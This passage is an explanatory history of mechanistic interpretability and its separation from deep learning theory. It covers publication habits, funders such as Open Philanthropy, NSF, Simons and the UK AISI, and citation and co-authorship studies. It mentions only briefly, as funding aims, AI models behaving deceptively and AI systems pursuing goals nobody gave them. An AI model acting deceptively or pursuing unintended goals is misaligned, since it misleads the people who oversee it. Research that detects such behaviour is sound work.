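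Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability could speed up AI development by directly producing a better model, inspiring someone else's design, or making experiments faster. They knew of no clear case where it had directly produced a better model, but they knew of two papers whose authors confirmed that a core motivation was Anthropic's work on induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns. They also suspected that better interpretability tools would be more useful both for safety and for making models more powerful. If so, the small number of harmful cases might only mean that the tools were still weak.

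Hobbhahn and Chan advised researchers to match the audience to the risk. Researchers could share a document privately with people they trusted, post on a forum, put a paper on arXiv or submit it to a conference, and each step would reach more people. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended starting with a small trusted group for work that could greatly advance AI, and publishing low-risk work widely. They thought that interpretability suited academic venues better than other AI safety work did, and that finding yet another circuit carried very little risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore overstate the post's position when they cite it as an example of people advocating against publication. When Hobbhahn and Chan asked other researchers for their views, Nanda replied that newcomers worried far too much about the risks of publishing, while another respondent wanted more secrecy and suggested confidentiality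 agreements between organizations.

Fear of speeding up AI is a stronger reason to keep a result private than to post it on a public forum instead of submitting it to a conference. Hobbhahn and Chan answered that forum readers are more likely to care about safety. That may be true, but they also noted that a popular post can spread well beyond the forum.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recorded three more reasons for not writing papers. His *Publish or Perish* (2023) retells a few conversations with people in AI safety as a short dialogue. They say that papers are a lot of work and that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. When Krueger answers that strangers might have valuable expertise, they agree but say they don't know how to write machine learning papers. He suggests that they learn or hire someone, and they reply that they are all too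 busy and nobody wants to.

These reasons come from what Krueger calls a stylized account of a few conversations. That is weaker evidence than Transformer suggests by presenting them as the reasons AI safety researchers outside academia tend to give. The account also covers AI safety in general, and it is not about people at companies that build large models, such as the Anthropic team.

### The argument over Krueger's post

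Krueger concluded that funders should require work that outsiders can read and judge. Krueger also suggested, cynically, that not publishing creates a "moat" around a topic. Newcomers have to talk to the people already working on it, who don't have to worry about a more skilled competitor making their work obsolete.

Several commenters rejected the idea of a moat. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link and read a forum post. Another said that people who only post on LessWrong get fewer citations and risk having others take their ideas. This commenter thought it much more plausible that people overestimate the effort of academic writing because they find it boring. Krueger replied that people could have created a moat without intending to.

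The main objection to publishing at machine learning conferences was the time it took. A commenter who works on the brain and AI safety estimated that, for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would cut the amount of research they did by half or more. The commenter also thought that academics who care about AI safety would pass on the good ideas anyway. In two years of full-time work, the commenter had published no peer-reviewed papers on the subject, but wrote posts for neuroscientists and emailed them directly. Some neuroscientists had said that hardly anyone else had read their papers so closely.

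The best argument for publishing came from a commenter who called it a public good. The author does the work of writing a paper, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Authors who weigh only their own effort and benefit will therefore publish too little, even if each of them judges correctly. The commenter added that forum authors can easily believe they are making progress on ideas that reviewers would quickly recognize as a repeat of earlier work.

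The public-good argument applies well to the gap between interpretability and theory. Interpretability researchers don't take into account the theorist who could have explained a circuit but never heard of it. Writing to experts directly would help, but people as proactive as the colleague who emailed neuroscientists are very unusual, as the same commenter said.

### Where the founders came from

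The founders of mechanistic interpretability do not seem to have started out in theory and then left it. *Zoom In*, one of their early papers, has 44 references, and none is a work of learning theory, approximation theory or tropical geometry. The closest is an experimental paper about how much a network's generalization depends on single directions. Seven references are to neuroscience or systems biology, and the list also includes Robert Hooke's book of microscope drawings from the 1660s. Most of the others are about image networks and ways to visualize what they have learned.

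The founders' careers fit this pattern. The list includes four earlier articles on visualizing networks that Olah co-wrote, two of them with Carter. Olah first presented the ideas in *Zoom In* in a keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization and AI, and later presented them at a neuroscience centre and elsewhere. Olah and colleagues thank neuroscientists at length, partly for pointing out weaknesses in their methods.

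The *Zoom In* team had some contact with theory. Gabriel Goh, a co-author, had written an interactive article for Distill on momentum, a way to speed up gradient descent and a standard topic in optimization theory. *Zoom In* thanks forty colleagues for support and comments, including Preetum Nakkiran and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who both worked on theoretical questions about deep learning. The Anthropic team's first paper was much more mathematical. The team said that most of the paper's mathematical observations were not new, and that Dong and colleagues had derived the same breakdown of a transformer into paths while studying what transformers can represent.

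The founders came mainly from visualization rather than theory and took neuroscience as their model, although they knew some theorists and some of their results. *Zoom In* appeared in a journal before the field moved to forums and company websites, and it cited no theory, so the gap already existed. Self-publishing can't have caused the separation, but it may have prolonged it, because researchers dealt with outside reviewers less often.

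Peer review might not have changed much either. A conference would probably have sent a circuits paper to other interpretability researchers, not to theorists. Those reviewers could have pointed out overlaps with work in NLP interpretability, where researchers later complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods. But by 2020 theorists had written little about what particular units in a trained network do, so a reviewer would have had few theoretical papers to recommend.

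### Publishing since 2023

Researchers began to take more of this work to conferences in 2023. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the first conference papers to use the label "mechanistic interpretability" appeared that year at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. One of them, a study by Nanda and colleagues of small networks that learn modular addition, had already spread online. Nanda said that fitting it to academic interests and language took a lot of effort, and he hoped it would make academics more interested in the field.

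ICML, another large conference, hosted its first workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences for NLP interpretability, changed a preprint policy that had deterred mechanistic interpretability researchers, but they still rarely attended its meetings. A later commenter on Krueger's post saw significant movement towards academic publishing in the two years after it appeared.

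Cunningham and colleagues published their paper on sparse autoencoders at ICLR in 2024, while Anthropic skipped peer review and posted its 2023 report on the subject on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Anthropic's report still prompted a lot of follow-up work, so the team did not lose influence within the field.

Anthropic has continued to publish major results on its own site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The contents page lists two long reports from March 2025 on how to trace a language model's computation and what this revealed about a Claude model. The site's feed, as relayed by RSS Parrot, shows another major report in July 2026, about a small set of internal representations that Claude can report on and reason with.

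The site also publishes a series of shorter notes. Olah returned to the ideas of the first transformer paper in one of them, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and says it will probably never write papers about some of them.

The June 2026 note shows how much one of these updates can contain. Three researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation, instead of on each token (a word or part of a word). They asked a Claude model to pick out the right turn from ten using only autoencoder features. It succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the usual per-token features. But when asked which set described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged features 77% of the time. The note had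 a named editor and linked to a full paper with more experiments.

LessWrong is also still in use. Its *Transformer Circuits* topic page lists a technical post from February 2026 about a flaw in a newer method for finding circuits.

Company staff don't always decide where their work appears. Transformer reports that around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their employees could publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff there checked papers and blog posts, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was sound. Some researchers avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing.

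## Who paid for each kind of work

Some mechanistic interpretability researchers drew salaries from companies that also vetted their papers. Philanthropists worried about AI paid for much of the field's other work, and venture investors joined them later. Deep learning theory has relied on government science agencies, the Simons Foundation and university posts.

### Money for interpretability

Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic employed the founders of circuit research. AI companies don't generally publish what a research team costs. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), safety staff made up less than 5% of employees at each of five large AI companies, and interpretability is only one part of safety. But even a small team of twenty people would cost $10 million a year at $500,000 per person, which is an invented but plausible figure.

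Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It has strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. In October 2021 it asked for proposals on AI alignment, the problem of getting highly capable AI systems to do what their designers intended. It offered up to $1 million over two years, and the call was open to people in universities, in companies or working alone. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) listed four research directions, including interpretability. Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote the description of the interpretability direction.

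Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients of awards that totaled $16.6 million in April 2022. Six are listed under interpretability, and all six worked at universities. They included Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the main workshop on NLP interpretability, and Surya Ganguli, a Stanford researcher who uses physics to study how networks learn.

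Open Philanthropy then issued a larger call, *Request for Proposals* (2025), with about $40 million for 21 research areas. Seven of the areas concerned model transparency, including one on finding the features that a network represents.

Open Philanthropy's total spending on technical safety is hard to determine because published figures count different things. For 2024, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports about $12 million for alignment and oversight projects, a dataset of AI safety funding posted on LessWrong in 2026 lists about $28 million for technical safety, and Open Philanthropy's own figure is about $50 million. None of these figures separates out interpretability. Transformer, which Open Philanthropy also funds, gives a much broader total of more than $205 million since January 2024 for everything under the heading "navigating transformative AI".

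The Long-Term Future Fund, another funder close to effective altruism, is much smaller. The LessWrong dataset lists $6.4 million in grants from the fund across all of AI safety.

Many newcomers enter the field through MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Donors close to effective altruism pay for much of it. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

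Venture money came later but in larger amounts. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, the company raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, with Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The two rounds total twelve times the April 2022 awards, although a company also has to spend on products and sales.

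Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested in the second round. His philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, also pays for interpretability research. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models.

### Money for theory

In August 2020 the US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, announced two teams that would study the foundations of deep learning. According to NSF, each team would receive $10 million over five years. The University of California, Berkeley led one team and Johns Hopkins University led the other. In their call for proposals, the funders had asked for mathematicians, statisticians, electrical engineers and theoretical computer scientists. The Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations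 on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* lists Peter Bartlett, a learning theorist, as the Berkeley team's director.

The US Navy's research office also funded theory. Rice University's *Researchers set sights on theory of deep learning* (2020) describes a five-year, $7.5 million grant to researchers at seven universities, led by the engineer Richard Baraniuk. The group included Ronald DeVore, who co-wrote the survey of approximation theory that supplied the breakpoint count for the ramp network. Another part of the project used formal verification, a way of trying to prove that a system behaves as intended.

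In 2025 the Simons Foundation launched a collaboration on the physics of learning, with up to $2 million a year for four years and a possible three-year extension. Ganguli directs the 17-member group, which includes Maissam Barkeshli, who helped trace most of μP's advantage to a single layer.

Individual researchers get much smaller grants. NSF's CAREER award to Jason Lee at Berkeley for "Towards a Theory of Deep Learning" is worth about $583,000. Part of the project compares trained networks with their fixed-kernel counterparts to show that, unlike kernels, networks can learn features.

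Universities pay most theorists' salaries, and the Simons Foundation employs scientists directly at its Flatiron Institute. Lists of grants can omit decades of work funded by a professor's salary, just as they can omit work done by Anthropic employees.

The two theory programmes of 2020 came to $27.5 million over five years. Interpretability's part of the April 2022 awards was at most $6 million, if Open Philanthropy kept to its limit of $1 million per proposal. Theory therefore probably received more money from large public grants at the start of the decade. Interpretability received more through company salaries, and companies also had the computers and the newest models.

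### What governments now pay for

Outside the United States, governments began to spend heavily on AI safety in 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic also backs the fund.

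UK AISI's Alignment Project funds both kinds of work. The institute's *AISI Alignment Project* lists learning theory and interpretability as separate priorities. Its *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that the institute deliberately chose areas that people in AI safety underrate.

One grant went to Ganguli and the physicist Eva Silverstein, who also belongs to the Simons collaboration. They are testing a training algorithm designed to reach solutions with known probabilities. With today's algorithms, it is hard to predict which solution a network will reach. If theirs works at scale, developers might be able to steer training away from simple solutions that behave badly. Ganguli has now received support from Open Philanthropy, the Simons Foundation and the British government for closely related work.

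The fund's future is uncertain. In February 2026, AISI expected to open a second round that summer, and the UK government also promised one in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But AISI now writes in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, contributes to the Alignment Project and has budgeted £59 million for its own programme, Safeguarded AI. Its goal is to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave, so the programme is closer to formal verification than to research on circuits or learning theory.

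According to Transformer, US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. One exception is a $20 million NSF programme on safe learning systems, though Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of that.

### One million dollars or several?

The LessWrong dataset has only $1.04 million in grants for interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities linked to effective altruism have given "millions" for mechanistic interpretability. They refer readers to the grant records of Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but give no total and don't explain how they counted.

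The dataset's compiler recorded 79 grants worth $763.6 million and assigned most of them to one research direction each. Grants that cover several directions couldn't be assigned this way, so $83.6 million has no specific direction. Another $326 million is listed under field-building, which includes funds and fellowships, so a fellowship that trained someone in interpretability may not count toward the interpretability total. The dataset excludes company salaries and lists venture investment separately. It runs to June 2026 but is incomplete. For example, it omits the second of Goodfire's two funding rounds.

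The April 2022 awards alone suggest that $1.04 million is too low. An equal split among the 24 recipients would have given each about $690,000, and the six in interpretability about $4.1 million. The actual shares may have been quite different, but "millions" is more believable.

The compiler used the smaller figure to calculate that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its grants, given the average number of papers per dollar in AI safety. Adding $4.1 million would multiply the funding by five and cut that ratio to about seven. Counting company salaries would cut it further.

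Another count from 2026 uses the acknowledgments in papers. Its compilers used a language model to identify safety papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. They then searched about 2,300 of these papers for a fixed list of safety organizations and funders. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

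These numbers show which safety funder academics thank most often, but they are weak evidence about interpretability in particular. Although interpretability was the largest topic among the papers, the compilers published funder totals only for all safety topics combined. An acknowledgment for $5,000 counts as much as one for $1 million. The search could miss credits deep in an appendix, and it excluded everything researchers posted on forums or on Anthropic's site. The list included only safety funders, so a general science agency could have funded more of these papers without appearing in the totals.

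### Did the money cause the split?

Funders gave researchers reasons to work on different questions. Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risk that advanced AI systems would pursue goals nobody gave them, and in 2025 it told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to that concern. NSF and the Simons Foundation wanted mathematical foundations. Students had to impress different people depending on which side they wanted support from. The rules also favoured different applicants, since an independent researcher could apply to Open Philanthropy but would have had little chance of joining a $10 million university team.

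Researchers may already have had these concerns and looked for funders who shared them. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many people came to interpretability from outside the field because they thought that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding the models better would help. Someone with that motive had little reason to apply for a grant in approximation theory. Theorists had their own long-standing questions, and science agencies were used to paying for mathematics.

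The dates fit this second account better, at least for how the separation began. *Zoom In*, which cited no learning theory, came out in March 2020, five months before NSF announced its two teams, 19 months before Open Philanthropy's call, and before MATS became a route into the field. On the theory side, Zhang and colleagues had published the random-label experiment in 2016, and the tangent kernel dates from 2018.

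Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, three years before Olah's team there published *Zoom In*. The grant was for general support, so it is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy chose to fund circuit research. But concern about AI risk had already brought money to one of the places where that research began.

Funders had more opportunity to shape the field after 2021, when many more people were joining it. MATS could introduce someone with no machine learning background to interpretability without a course in learning theory. Established academics also had a reason to adopt the new label. Saphra and Wiegreffe include "Funders need grant recipients" in a half-joking list of reasons to work on mechanistic interpretability.

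Yet theorists could also seek funding from Open Philanthropy. It supported Ganguli in 2022, and its 2025 call included theoretical work on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one solution rather than another. It was especially interested in theory about how well models generalize and how their internal structure develops. The topic was not among those it starred as favourites, but theorists willing to discuss AI risk could apply.

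The funders' stated aims also overlapped. An NSF director spoke of discovering "the mechanisms by which deep learning algorithms work", and the I in THEORINET, the name of the Johns Hopkins team, stands for "interpretable". Baraniuk complained that nobody could say why a trained network made a particular decision. Interpretability researchers give similar reasons for their work. But the funders gave the problem to people with different training, who kept using the methods they knew.

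Funding therefore probably prolonged the separation more than it caused it. A better test would compare winners of these grants with similar applicants who didn't win, and check whether the winners later read and cited less of the other field.

### Hendrycks's charge against the grantmakers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks funders and Anthropic made mechanistic interpretability more prominent than it deserved to be. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that attention should follow a field's track record and not mainly "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He says companies and institutes had spent millions of dollars on the field over more than a decade, with "roughly nonexistent" returns.

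Hendrycks reviews five lines of work that had disappointed. One is the sparse autoencoder, which Google DeepMind made a lower priority in March 2025 after it did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Another is the saliency map, an odd choice because Olah had offered circuits as an alternative to it. Hendrycks also has a stake in the argument because he helped develop representation engineering, a rival approach that studies patterns across many neurons instead of individual circuits.

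Hendrycks's article gives more evidence about results than about funding. It names no grant and gives no example of a funder following Anthropic's taste in research. There is still some evidence of influence. Olah wrote the interpretability part of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call while working at Anthropic, and Anthropic later invested in Goodfire. Transformer also describes close friendships and working ties between funders and safety researchers, and warns that these can let a few ideas dominate.

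People outside Anthropic had their own reasons for supporting the work. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had not worked on interpretability, wrote in reply to Olah's text that interpretability could provide "compelling warnings about future risks". He had become much more optimistic about the approach over the previous four years and credited Olah with championing it. Others doubt that safety funders made much difference, since companies have commercial reasons to understand their products.

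Open Philanthropy was also less committed to Anthropic's methods than the charge implies. In its 2025 call for proposals, which closed a month before Hendrycks's article appeared, it conceded that interpretability had found few real uses and had rarely beaten methods that ignore a model's internals. It also asked for ways to find features other than sparse autoencoders, the method Anthropic had done most to popularize.

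Hendrycks later went further in a forum comment and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. Many readers disagreed, which surprised him. One replied that a few people have far more influence on the world than others, and that a community should be able to recognize them.

The acknowledgments tally is some evidence against the idea that grantmakers inflated the field. In 2026, 150 of 954 safety papers had a link to any organization or funder on the list, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019, so most of the growth since 2019 came from people without visible support from those organizations and funders. But Anthropic can also influence researchers it doesn't fund, many of whom took up sparse autoencoders after its 2023 report on them.

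## What citation and venue counts show

Citations are a more direct sign than separate funding of whether researchers in the two fields read each other's work, but nobody appears to have counted how often mechanistic interpretability papers cite deep learning theory, or the reverse. The closest studies measure other divisions within AI research.

A direct measure would be theory's share of the citations in interpretability papers divided by theory's share of the papers available to cite. A ratio of 1 would mean that interpretability researchers cite theory as often as if they chose papers at random. Hypothetically, if theory made up 10% of the available papers and received 2% of the citations, the ratio would be 0.2.

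It is hard to decide which papers belong to which field. Saphra and Wiegreffe separate mechanistic interpretability from the older NLP interpretability by the lead authors' backgrounds, because the methods are often the same. By that rule, a learning theorist's paper on induction heads would count as theory, and an Anthropic researcher's citation of it would count as a citation between fields. If we sorted papers by topic, the same paper would count as interpretability, so the citation would fall within one field and the gap would look wider.

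Bibliographic databases also miss much of the field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that a database search for the field's name together with "machine learning" found only 23 publications from 2024. Searching for the name alone was too broad, because medical researchers also write about mechanistic explanations. Posts on LessWrong and reports on Anthropic's site, which made up most of the field's output until mid-2023, are even harder to count.

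### How often neighbouring fields cite each other

Most research fields cite themselves more than chance would predict, so a low ratio between interpretability and theory would not be remarkable by itself. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) provide a baseline in *How Does Research Evolve?*, which covers 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 in language research, computer vision, and general machine learning (NeurIPS only). They compared 138,049 citations between these papers with citations chosen at random.

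From 2022 to 2024, papers in each group cited their own group about twice as often as expected from its share of the collection. Language papers made up 41% of the collection but received about 16% of the NeurIPS papers' citations, or 0.38 times the expected rate, while other NeurIPS papers received 65%. Vision papers cited language papers at 0.11 times the expected rate, but cited NeurIPS papers slightly more than expected, at 1.12 times the rate.

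A ratio of 0.4 between interpretability and theory would therefore be ordinary for neighbouring fields, while 0.1 would suggest a real divide. Muntakim and colleagues' data can't show this ratio because they treat NeurIPS as a single community. If a circuits paper at NeurIPS cites a theorem from the same conference, they count the citation as internal.

People who publish at the same conference don't necessarily cite each other. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Saphra, 2022) describes a citation graph of NeurIPS papers in which American and Chinese institutions cite each other much less than they cite institutions in their own region. Interpretability researchers could likewise move to NeurIPS in large numbers without theorists reading more of their work.

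### Images and text at ICML and COLT

Theory and interpretability may also have separated because they studied different kinds of data. In *Against Monodomainism*, Saphra (2021) searched the ICML 2020 papers on Google Scholar and found 541 that cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 169 that cited the Association for Computational Linguistics or its sister conferences. ICML accepted 1,084 papers that year, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2020 Venue Overview*, so about half cited the vision conference and 16% cited the language ones.

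Saphra also searched for standard datasets. MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, appeared in 264 of the ICML papers, while two common text datasets, Wikitext and the Penn Treebank, appeared in 16. Saphra argues that machine learning researchers knew so little about how language models learn partly because they treated images as the default and text as an application.

The Circuits researchers' move from image networks to language models in 2021 may have left the two fields with fewer examples in common. Saphra's count compares conferences, not research topics, so it doesn't test this.

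Saphra ran the same search on COLT, the main conference for learning theory. Among its papers since 2017, 13 cited a language conference and 23 cited the vision conference CVPR. Both numbers are small, possibly because many COLT papers prove theorems that don't depend on any particular kind of data. Learning theorists who don't cite language research may therefore be indifferent to applications in general rather than to interpretability in particular.

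### Interpretability's influence on language research

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) asked whether anyone outside interpretability uses its results. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, consisting of every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on language processing, along with the papers these cite and the papers that cite them. They used a classifier to predict the topics of papers outside the original set. On two test sets, it distinguished interpretability and analysis papers from others with 78% and 88% accuracy.

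Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from papers on other topics. A random 2023 paper on interpretability and analysis had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year. Interpretability and analysis also ranked second, after large language models, in betweenness centrality, which measures how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others.

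The researchers also surveyed 138 people in language research, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Among those who didn't, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas. Only nine of the 138 said it didn't affect their work at all. PhD students made up 41% of the sample. The respondents were volunteers, so people who like interpretability may be overrepresented.

A citation can also be weak evidence of influence. Other researchers cited the influential interpretability papers mostly as background and less often because they had used the methods. Judging by citation labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar, 28 of the 50 most cited papers on other topics were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. But among 456 papers that did draw heavily on the ten most cited interpretability papers, more than a third proposed a new method.

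Mosbach and colleagues show that interpretability in general isn't closed to outsiders. But they define interpretability much more broadly than circuit research, and their starting set leaves out ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, COLT and the forums. Their citation graph would therefore include a learning theory paper only if it cites or is cited by language research.

When Mosbach and colleagues asked in a survey what interpretability lacked, a quarter of the answers mentioned a big picture or a unified understanding. Theorists hope to provide roughly that, but the respondents did not ask for theorems in particular. They also wanted results that were more useful in practice, which theory might not give them.

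### Co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics

Another pair of fields with overlapping subjects is AI safety, which studies loss of control over AI systems, and AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often people in these fields write papers together. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. They counted an author whose papers matched only safety keywords as a safety author, one whose papers matched only ethics keywords as an ethics author, and everyone else as "mixed".

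Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same kind. This figure needs care, because just over half of the authors in the network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own group. The three percentages agree exactly if we leave out every collaboration that involves a mixed author. Let c be the number of collaborations between a safety author and an ethics author. The safety figure then implies 2.77c collaborations within safety, and the ethics figure implies 2.14c within ethics, so the overall share is

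(2.77c + 2.14c) / (2.77c + 2.14c + c) = 83.1%.

If this reading is right, the headline figure describes only specialists and leaves out many of the more active researchers because they had published on both subjects or on their overlap. The split among specialists is still large compared with random pairing, which would put about 51% of collaborations within a group, given 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors.

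Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which they interpret as dependence on a few brokers. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network and would appear between almost any two groups in it.

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because it shows active collaboration. Co-authorship is a stricter test, since people can use each other's papers for years without writing one together. A similar study of interpretability and theory would probably also find few joint papers, but it couldn't show whether the two sides ignored each other's results. It would also have to identify researchers who work in both fields, such as Surya Ganguli, who had funding for both.

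### Citation clusters

Researchers can also use an algorithm to group papers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, built a Map of Science that divides the world's research papers into clusters this way. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* identified eight clusters with many papers on robustness, interpretability or reward learning (in which researchers try to have a system learn its objective instead of giving it one).

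CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* also finds that interpretability terms appear in relatively few clusters, while "reliability", "safety" and "robustness" occur across AI research. One cluster on explainable AI had grown rapidly since 2017. This is consistent with interpretability being a specialty with its own literature, but privacy and security terms show the same pattern.

Using the map to measure the links between clusters of learning theory and interpretability would exaggerate the distance between them. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the guide to the map, the algorithm groups papers by the similarity of their text as well as by citations. Two fields that use different words for the same thing would tend to end up in different clusters even if they cited each other fairly often. The map also shows the literature at a single point in time, so it can't show when two fields separated.

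*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* clustered alignment research, including forum posts, and found a split within the field. One cluster, "alignment foundations", was published mostly on the Alignment Forum. It contained most of the field's seminal work but was largely disconnected from more applied research. So even people who shared a forum and a concern about AI risk could divide into foundational and applied groups. Interpretability and deep learning theory might likewise have separated even if they had shared venues and motives.

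### Interpretability papers at the three main conferences

The people who counted safety funders in papers' acknowledgments first classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Based on each paper's title and abstract, a language model assigned it to one of four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, or a combined class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The model placed 2,328 papers in AI safety and then assigned each of those a topic.

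Interpretability was the largest safety topic, with 657 papers, which is 28% of the safety papers and 1.2% of all accepted papers. Adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep systems working on deliberately misleading inputs, was the largest until interpretability passed it in 2023. The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025, and had already reached 999 in 2026 before NeurIPS.

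The figure of 657 depends heavily on how the compilers separated safety from explainability. In *Position*, a paper calling for better foundations in explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) counted 617 explainability papers at just six meetings of the same conferences between 2023 and 2025. That is more than the 471 papers on all safety topics in 2023 and 2024, so most explainability papers must have gone into another class. A paper would probably count as safety if it used a method to look for deception in a chatbot, but probably not if it used the same method to help doctors see why a network flagged a scan.

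The compilers also left out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts. The LessWrong dataset includes some of this work through an arXiv search for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing (training a simple classifier to read information from a network's activations). The search found about 34 papers in 2020 and 657 in 2025. The 2025 figure counts one year of preprints and only by coincidence matches the earlier total of 657 conference papers over eight years.

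Neither count gives a comparable number for theory. The conference classification has no category for it, so a theorem about generalization would most likely fall under general capabilities, along with new image generators and faster training methods. The totals therefore can't show whether the two fields are growing together or apart at these conferences.

### How much explainability research is mathematical

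Moshkovitz and colleagues address the question more directly, because they asked about mechanistic interpretability and mathematical theory in the same set of papers. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They also applied the questions to explainability papers from CVPR and ACL in 2025. The table gives three of the results, as shares of the explainability papers at each conference.

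| Meeting | Mainly mechanistic interpretability | Mainly mathematical theory | Formal definition of interpretability or explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 7.9% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 17.7% | 23.7% | 7.0% |
| ICLR 2024 | 19.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| ICML 2024 | 17.3% | 30.9% | 9.9% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 23.4% | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| ICLR 2025 | 30.1% | 20.9% | 11.0% |
| CVPR 2025 | 7.7% | 3.8% | 0% |
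| ACL 2025 | 26.8% | 1.8% | 3.6% |

Mechanistic interpretability's share rose, while theory's fluctuated without a clear trend. The earliest mechanistic figure, for ICML 2023, is based on only about 38 papers. At the language conference ACL, more than a quarter of the explainability papers were mechanistic, but only about two of 108 were mainly theoretical, so interpretability researchers who publish there probably see very little mathematics about their subject.

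At the machine learning conferences, about a fifth of the papers were mainly theoretical. This doesn't necessarily show contact between the two fields, because "theory" here means mathematics about explanations, such as a proof that a way of scoring inputs has some desirable property. It need not concern how networks train or generalize. Moshkovitz and colleagues looked more closely and found that the theoretical parts typically dealt with issues peripheral to explainability.

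They report the mechanistic and theoretical shares separately, but not how many papers were both. If the two labels were independent, about 4% of the 617 papers, or roughly 25, would have both. A much smaller number would suggest that even within explainability research, the people who study circuits are mostly not the people who prove theorems. The actual number would be easy to calculate from the existing answers to the 20 questions.

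### Complaints and single reference lists

Individual researchers have noticed missing citations but haven't counted them. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Yonatan Belinkov, who complained in 2023 that a representation engineering paper by Dan Hendrycks and others failed to engage with about five years of earlier work. They also note that the reading lists in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often go back only to 2021 or 2022. These complaints concern NLP interpretability, whose researchers could recognize their own methods in the newcomers' papers. Theorists would have had less reason to complain, since few of them had published work that a circuits paper would obviously repeat.

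Saphra and Wiegreffe's survey of the literature lists training dynamics, a central subject in deep learning theory, as a characteristic interest of the mechanistic community. NLP interpretability researchers also use automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract computers, to analyse language models. Contact between interpretability and mathematics may therefore be concentrated in a few topics, and a citation count averaged over the whole field could miss it.

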